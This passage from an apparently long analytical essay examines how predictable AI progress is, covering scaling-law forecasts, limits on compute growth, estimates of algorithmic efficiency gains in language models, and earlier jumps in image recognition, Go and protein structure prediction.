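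Small models tend to score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend to larger models. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by giving the small models help. In one version, they put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt and varied its length. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They could therefore fit one formula to both model size and the amount of help, and use it to predict how a large model would do with no help.

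Across two mathematics benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the median forecast error was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. In one case, a forecast made without hints from the two smallest models in a family predicted that a larger model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

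The method's best results came from Delphi, where the team could average over several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a benchmark with known solutions, so it is of little use for problems that nobody has solved.

These forecasts also assume that methods stay the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, and checked whether those limits held for later models. The limits mostly held, except in mathematics, where the limit kept rising. One would expect the forecast to fail there, given how much reasoning training improved models' performance in mathematics.

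### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now accounts for part of scale-driven progress, and its scaling laws are newer and less reliable. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R, the share of answers that are correct:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, says the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and describes extrapolation from early, low-compute runs as reliable.

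The ceiling is the hardest part to forecast. With B = 1, a curve that will eventually gain 30 points, with its midpoint at 3 units of compute, starts out much like one that will gain 60 points, with its midpoint at 6. At 0.3 units, both have gained about 3 points, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs with limited compute never get near the plateau. Its extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning. The forecasts of pre-training loss extrapolated much further, by factors of 300 and 10,000.

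Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting their curves, and they used results on problems of the same kind as those in training. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit how much the training will help with other kinds of work.

### How long can compute keep growing?

All these forecasts take the amount of compute as given. To predict when a result will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know when developers will have that compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute if existing growth rates continue. That is a little under fourfold growth a year from 2023, slower than the fivefold pace mentioned earlier. Trends in chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, so chip supply need not stop the growth. Power is a tighter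 constraint. The report projects that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and estimates that current efforts could support about 10. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), projected a need of only 1 to 5 gigawatts, so even projections based on physical infrastructure can change a lot in a year.

Forecasters disagree about whether a lack of training data will limit scaling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a 2024 analysis that concluded that, in 2030, data would not prevent a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that models in 2031 will have only a fifteenth of the training data they should have. It also projects that pre-training compute will grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year.

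Money and construction time may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next, and that each expansion would take longer to build. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre usually takes one to two years and a new advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It acknowledged that companies can sometimes build much faster; xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

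At the time, OpenAI's total compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, much more slowly than the largest training runs. Runs can grow faster than the total only by taking up a larger share of it each year. If a company's total compute grows at OpenAI's rate, and its largest run starts at 10% of that total and grows fivefold a year, the run will need 52% of the total after two years and 117% after three. Epoch AI therefore expected the fivefold pace to last perhaps one or two more years. Slower growth in compute would also leave researchers less of it for the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

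A slowdown from fivefold to 2.2-fold annual growth would roughly double the time needed for a thousandfold increase, from 4.3 years to 8.8. But forecasters can see the slowdown coming in chip orders and construction schedules.

### How large is the advantage?

Progress from scale is most predictable, relative to algorithmic breakthroughs, when the forecast is of loss. With the exponent of 0.048 given earlier, a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to a difference of about 4% in compute. For a developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year, that is about ten days of growth. By contrast, the illustrative count of three major advances in 13 years gave a middle 80% range of half a year to 15 years for the wait until the next one.

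Progress from scale has a much smaller advantage in predictability when it is measured by benchmark scores, where forecasts may miss by anything from a few points to most of the possible range. The advantage can disappear when forecasters try to predict which particular ability a larger model will gain. Before PaLM, someone trying to predict when language models would pass the Word in Context benchmark could not reliably tell whether that would take a larger training budget or a new idea.

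## How much past progress came from new algorithms, and was it smooth?

The case for extending a trend in algorithmic progress depends on measurements of the past. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Some researchers measure progress by fitting a statistical trend to published models. This can cover the whole field, but it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets because the two arrived together. Other researchers train models themselves, with and without a particular innovation, to isolate its effect, but few can afford to do this at the scale that matters.

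### Fitting a trend to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models and had the details they needed for about 230 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted a few standard collections of text, using a scaling law with the date added:

L = A / (N·e^(a(Y−Y₀)))^α + B / (D·e^(b(Y−Y₀)))^β

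As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. A later model performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it does, and a and b are the rates at which this advantage grows. Their sum is the growth rate of effective compute.

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a millionfold. They warn that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

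This trend is smooth because the formula assumes a constant exponential rate, which can't show a jump in one year and a lull in the next. The researchers did test for a single change of pace by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year of the Transformer, but only slightly faster after other cutoffs. They had too little data to rule out moderate changes.

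Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to a different assumption, that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Some are ahead, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit will attribute to data some of the gains that came from methods, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If they instead use less data because they already have the best product, the estimate will be too high. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, the first kind of bias reduced the estimate to 16.5% and the second raised it to 93%.

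Whitfill also makes a first guess at the size of the error. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the historical fit. Because the rate of progress has β in its denominator, the estimated rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the whole trend by that factor would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years. He warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and one comparison is weak support for such a large correction. But the uncertainty is clearly larger than the original confidence interval suggests.

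A later estimate avoids part of this problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, because models in the same family share a training recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute explained. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used. The yearly reduction is fivefold with Llama, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50.

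In the same data, capability grew nearly twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before it. That is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because the researchers' test found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

In a 2026 review of estimates of algorithmic progress, Epoch AI found error bars that stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers compare the compute and release dates of pairs of models with similar performance, which can give badly misleading results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year implies progress of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, concedes that Whitfill's objection may be devastating to that estimate. His best guess for all training, including post-training,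 is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

He also explains why a rate that high is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the later design about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to account for a gain that large.

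### Taking innovations out again

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the missing innovations. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. No swap doubled the compute needed. The largest increase, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers passing through it. Using the older rule for updating the parameters increased compute by a factor of 1.67, and using the older way of encoding word order increased it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for adjusting the size of the updates made a difference of less than 5%.

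These gains overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, implies that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure at that loss was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run even worse there than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit, so the swap would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed. Multiplying the gains reported in published papers is likely to overstate total progress.

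Other studies suggest gains of perhaps 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), 3-fold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold. The historical fit implies a 22,000-fold gain, about 290 times more than the identified innovations explain.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from advances whose value grows with scale. They trained Transformers of 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of 16 sizes, up to 20.5 million. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the remaining loss from a Transformer and 14% from an LSTM. As a result, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer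 compute needed to reach the same loss grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. But a Transformer without the main improvements since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements are worth about the same at any scale.

The researchers then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They used logarithms to divide up the total gain because the individual gains multiply.

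| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total. The total implies progress of 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. Early commentary on the paper, including Epoch AI's review, quotes a total above 20,000 from an earlier version, which seemed to account for the full 22,000.

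### Correcting a mistake about scale

The second change in the table corrected an error. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. By their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and text should grow about equally, so the same developer should increase each about tenfold.

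Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments, parameters that the original team left out of its count, and a setting that it kept constant but should have varied. Correcting the error helps more at larger scales. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues, the correction gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but is equivalent to having 1.8 times the compute at 10²¹ and 7.3 times at 10²³. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time. These figures assume that developers followed the old rule and then switched to the new one, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

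*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error Chinchilla corrected lasted two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. So although the correction is counted as an algorithmic advance, most of its value came from growth in compute, which probably also helped bring it about.

### How far the experiments can carry the argument

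The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by their sizes and the amount of text. The total of 3,360 depends on extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude, from a range that covers only one or two. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the lines' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but two changes would still produce most of it in either case.

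The comparison also requires guessing how a well-tuned LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP would perform, because nobody has built one. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have given the LSTM a better slope. But they also cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs when modelling speech. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but nobody knows how large it would be against a well-tuned LSTM at 10²² FLOP.

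Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided advances in a similar way but used a different method. They call advances that depend on scale compute-dependent and the rest compute-independent. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold, based on the original translation experiments. In those experiments, the base Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German model using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹. In their own tests on small models, compute-independent advances gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Models with compute-dependent advances did worse than the baseline at smaller sizes and matched it only as they grew.

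The two groups disagree about how much mixture-of-experts designs help. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7 times that depends on scale, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 times. Neither group measured the gain at the scale of a leading model. If the higher estimate is right, mixture-of-experts is a third major change, alongside the Transformer and Chinchilla.

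### Progress relative to what?

If the value of an advance grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of one design that differ only in training compute, which rises every year at the historical pace. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each increase in compute widens the gap. When the comparison is with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

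After five years, the advantage over LSTMs has grown 11.5-fold without any new invention. A researcher who measured only that advantage would report rapid and very steady algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains the eight-month halving time this way and calls it mostly an artefact of the method. On this account, the historical fit spreads the growing benefit of a single switch over all the years that followed.

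A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without a reference method and a level of compute. For a forecaster, it also matters whether compute will keep growing. The usual calculation of effective compute multiplies growth in compute by a separate rate of algorithmic progress, which assumes that algorithmic progress would continue even if compute stopped growing. In the example above, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If that slowed to 2.2-fold, the apparent progress against LSTMs would fall from 63% a year to about 31%, and to zero if compute stopped growing. A forecast that assumes slower growth in compute but keeps the old rate of algorithmic progress would then be too optimistic.

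Scale-dependence supports the opposing view in one respect, because if much of the measured trend follows compute, it is about as predictable as compute. But this predictability doesn't extend to new ideas. Between 2018 and 2023, someone who couldn't foresee any invention could still have predicted a trend measured against LSTMs almost perfectly.

### The part that came from data

None of these experiments varied the training text, so they miss whatever part of past progress came from choosing it better. Researchers tried to measure that part in the experiment described earlier, in which better data was worth 12.0 times the compute and better training recipes 3.7 times. They trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. A model's loss depends on the text it learned from, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice,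 rather than by loss.

The best data and the best recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, which would be about 44-fold. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a later and more varied dataset, did much worse than the one from 2019, probably because the benchmarks favor ordinary web prose and the Pile contains a lot of legal and scientific text.

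The researchers doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits from strict filtering, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The researchers also tuned the training settings only partially, and a benchmark for coding would probably have favoured different data. The evidence conflicts even at moderate scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most historical web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, though its authors claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

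Leading developers also do much more with data than filter it. Epoch AI discusses an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. People also write training data, and Surge AI, a company that sells it, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation makes progress look faster than it is for anyone trying to build the best model.

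Data probably explains a large part of the high estimates of progress, since those mostly come from benchmark scores, which targeted data improves directly. It explains less of the 22,000-fold figure, which comes from predicting ordinary text.

Nanochat, a recent open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently. The author, who says he has no experience of training language models, chose these factors to show that his account was plausible. They aren't measurements, but they do show that costs can fall this much through several smaller improvements, without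 a major invention.

### A steady stream or a few large shifts

The historical fit and the experiments differ most on the Transformer. Ho and colleagues credit it with a 7.2-fold gain, which is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a log scale, or nearly two years' worth. They attribute the rest to a steady stream of other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, which leaves very little for other improvements. Much of the difference comes from how the two methods assign credit. The fit treats the Transformer's advantage as nearly constant, so any benefit that appeared later, as models grew, counts as general progress over time. The experiments attribute that benefit to the Transformer.

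On the second reading, algorithmic progress consists of rare large shifts separated by long periods of small refinements. This reading fits changes to the architecture better, because Gundlach and colleagues looked for steady small gains in the obvious places and found little. Even if the missing factor of 6.5 consisted entirely of small gains, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for about seven-tenths of the 22,000-fold total. But their experiments leave out post-training and everything after 2023, and they could test only published innovations.

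People inside the companies describe a mix of small and large improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some about 2, and a very few about 10. It takes roughly 13 of the smallest to equal one of the largest, so a company could make small discoveries steadily and still owe much of its progress to a few big ones. Amodei guessed that the total came to about fourfold a year. The post suggests that this figure may count some gains twice. A company that buys more chips, finds that they spend less of their time on useful work, and then fixes the problem may record the fix as algorithmic progress and the chips as growth in compute.

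Improvements in data better fit the view that progress was steady. They come from many separate efforts to collect and filter text, and no single dataset seems to have mattered as much for data as the Transformer did for architecture. They may also help explain why, as Epoch AI observed in its review, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If measured progress came only from old inventions becoming more useful with scale, it should have slowed along with compute growth. Reasoning models are another part of the explanation. Their gain over conventional models was roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, and their arrival looks more like a large shift than a small refinement.

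A smooth historical trend can combine a stream of data improvements, which a forecaster can reasonably extend for a while, with a few inventions whose benefits grow with compute. The trend is least useful for predicting the next large shift. Gundlach and colleagues count two changes from 2012 to 2023 that mattered greatly at scale, one of which corrected a two-year-old mistake, and two events are very little evidence for estimating how often such changes occur.

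## Which sudden advances came before large language models?

Language models have had only a few large shifts in method, but other branches of AI had earlier shifts that are better documented. Image recognition, the board game Go and protein structure prediction each had years of public scores before a new system jumped ahead. Researchers can use those scores to check how far each jump departed from the earlier trend, and how much of it came from new ideas rather than from compute or data.

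### Image recognition, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. In the annual contest built on it, entrants received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and wrote programs to label new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and failed if none was right. The winner failed on 28.2% of the photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that failed on 15.3%. The runner-up failed on 26.2%, slightly more than the previous year's winner.

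Some specialists had expected slow progress. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks tends to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, quotes this along with an email in which Davis acknowledged that startling improvements sometimes happen, giving Hinton's recent success in a contest as an example.

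AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that was already decades old. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects. Kunihiko Fukushima described such a network in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had trained one to read handwritten digits by 1989. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about 1,000 times as many as LeNet, the group's 1998 version.

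A network that large needed far more data and computing power than researchers had in the 1990s. Even in 2012, Pascal VOC, an older image contest, offered only about 11,500 labelled images in 20 categories. AlexNet would probably have memorised a set that small instead of learning anything general from it. The Toronto team trained AlexNet for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. If the cards ran at about a third of their peak speed, the training took 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At a billion operations a second, which is faster than most desktop computers of the late 1990s, it would have taken 16 years.

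The team also used some recent improvements in method. Its network had a simpler kind of unit that trained several times faster, and it used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Nobody knows how well a LeNet of the same size would have done without these changes. But AlexNet nearly counts as a result that a developer could have gotten by spending more on a known method, if the spending covers ImageNet as well as the chips. The Toronto researchers expected that faster chips and larger datasets alone would improve their results.

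AI Impacts, a project that researches how AI may develop, measured how sudden the advance was in its case study *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* by converting it into years of earlier progress. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points the next year, when AlexNet reached 16.4% without extra training images. That is nearly four years' progress in one year, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. Because halving a small error is usually harder than taking a few points off a large one, the study also measures progress by the logarithm of the error and by its inverse, which put AlexNet about four and six years early. Using the 15.3% error AlexNet reached with extra training images, the three measures put it 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years early.

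All of these are less than the ten years that AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) requires to count a jump as substantial. However, although AlexNet's jump was clearly large, the earlier trend consists of one interval between two contests, which is too little data to measure the jump in years. If the runner-up's score shows how well the older methods performed by 2012, they had stopped improving, and no number of years at that rate would have produced AlexNet's result.

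Others adopted the method almost at once. The winning error rate fell to about 7% in 2014, below 4% in 2015, and 2.3% in 2017, the contest's final year. The better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. General-purpose models now routinely recognise everyday objects in clear photographs.

### Go, 2015 and 2016

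Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Amateurs rise through the kyu ranks and then the dan ranks, up to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale above that. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one free move at the start of the game.

Until 2015 the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each move leads to a win, and spends more time on the moves that are doing well. This avoids having to judge an unfinished position, which is much harder in Go than in chess. Researchers began using the technique around 2005, and programs improved rapidly. Zen, one of the best, gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013, according to Grace's reading of its ratings on a public server.

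Progress then seemed to be slowing. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) rated the best programs as very strong amateurs. They had helped build Fuego, a leading program, and expected to match the human masters "eventually" by adding a little Go knowledge to the random games. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that this would take maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

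Seventeen months later, in October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described how it worked in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, and AlphaGo averages that estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human experts, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Those games also supplied the positions and results for training the value network.

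The policy network had forerunners. Researchers had applied convolutional networks to Go since 1994, with modest success. In 2008 a network with one hidden layer predicted 34.6% of expert moves but could not play at a reasonable level. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported 44.4% with a deeper network. The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55%, about as accurate as a 6-dan amateur. It also found that larger networks played much better. A small three-layer network won 3.4% of its games against GnuGo, an older program, while a 12-layer network won 97.2%.

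This network did not search future moves, yet it played about as well as some search programs that considered two million positions per move. It won only about one game in ten against Pachi, a stronger program, when Pachi used its full search. When Maddison and colleagues combined the network with a tree search, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. All of them went on to work on AlphaGo, and most of its method was in print ten months before the match. The main missing part was a working value network. Maddison and colleagues noted that many researchers had concluded that learning to evaluate Go positions was impossible.

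Computing power explains part of AlphaGo's jump in performance. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had reported using. He argues that AlphaGo was only slightly better than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen when it ran on one GPU. He also notes that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while some rival programs had one or two.

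DeepMind's published ratings suggest that most of AlphaGo's lead over the Go program Crazy Stone remains after a fair correction for playing hardware. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 250 points ahead should win about four games in five. Crazy Stone had about 1,930 points, AlphaGo with one graphics chip about 2,180, AlphaGo on one machine with eight chips 2,890, and the cluster that beat Fan Hui 3,140. The single machine with eight chips thus had about four-fifths of the cluster's lead over Crazy Stone. The one-chip version is a harsh comparison because adding a second chip raised the rating by more than 500 points, which suggests that the speed of the networks had been limiting the search. These comparisons don't correct for training, which used 50 graphics chips for about four weeks.

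The jump looks smaller against the earlier trend. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, beat the other leading programs even after giving them four free moves. That handicap is worth about four ranks, so at one rank a year AlphaGo was at least four years ahead of its rivals, or eight if progress had slowed to half that pace. The version running on a cluster was further ahead. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Yamashita was partly lucky, since updating his forecast during the slowdown would have pushed the date back.

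Small teams were also improving quickly once they adopted neural networks. Facebook's program gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Even without DeepMind, progress would probably have sped up, though later and less sharply. "A decade early" therefore overstates DeepMind's jump, which was still several years ahead of the trend.

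AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. That October, DeepMind described a version trained only by playing itself, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Brundage had asked in 2016 whether AlphaGo depended on records of human games, and the new version showed that it didn't need them. Professionals now train with programs much stronger than themselves, but these programs still have blind spots. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading one in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to attack it.

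### Protein structure, 2018 and 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. A prediction that scores about 90 is comparable in accuracy to a laboratory measurement.

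The hardest targets are proteins with no known relative of similar shape to copy from. On these, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2018 and scored just under 60. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2, an almost completely new system, and scored 87.

The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, reviewed the 2018 result on his blog. He wrote that progress had nearly stagnated for a decade until the contests of 2014 and 2016, and judged that AlphaFold had made about twice the recent average gain. He added that if the new pace continued, people might be able to call the problem solved in about four years, at least for a protein's overall shape, but it took only two years.

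The first AlphaFold built on a method that other groups were already using. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore compare related proteins from many species to find pairs that are probably close together. Statisticians and physicists had worked out how to extract this signal by about 2011, and Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago improved the method a few years later with deep convolutional networks. AlphaFold's convolutional network predicted the distance between each pair, while most earlier methods predicted only whether the two touched. A separate procedure then bent a model of the chain until its distances fitted the predictions.

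For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced this two-stage design with one network that goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms. The network uses attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, to pass information back and forth between a table of related sequences and a table of pairs of amino acids. Part of the design reflects the geometry of triangles, in which A can't be far from C if both are close to B. A final module places each amino acid in space, and the network's output is then fed back in to be refined. Because DeepMind trained all of this together, training could use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step. In the first system, the network learned only to predict distances, whether or not they led to a good structure.

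DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with much less compute than the leading language models of the time required. It used 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about 11 days. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the training took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, released the same year. Data mattered more than compute. Laboratories had spent half a century filling a public archive with about 170,000 measured protein structures, and DeepMind added its own confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

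All of that archive was open to everyone, and many groups could have paid for the chips. In 2021, after seeing DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2's design at the contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 with less hardware. This suggests that other groups had mainly lacked the design, and perhaps the confidence that it would work.

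It is hard to say how many years early AlphaFold 2 was, because the answer depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. If AlphaFold's 2018 gain of about 19 points was twice the usual two-year gain, the usual pace was about 5 points a year. At that pace, the 47 points gained between 2016 and 2020 would have taken nine or ten years instead of four. But someone who treated the 2018 gain as the new trend would have expected a score of about 78 in 2020, and AlphaFold 2's actual score only about a year later.

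DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. Predicting how proteins move and change shape is still much harder than predicting a single folded structure.

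### What was visible a year earlier

The three systems differ most in how much of their design was new.

| | AlexNet | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in print | Convolutional networks, training on graphics cards | Tree search, move-prediction networks, learning from self-play | Mutation signal, attention |
| New | A few training techniques, much larger size | A working value network, and its combination with search | Most of the network's design |
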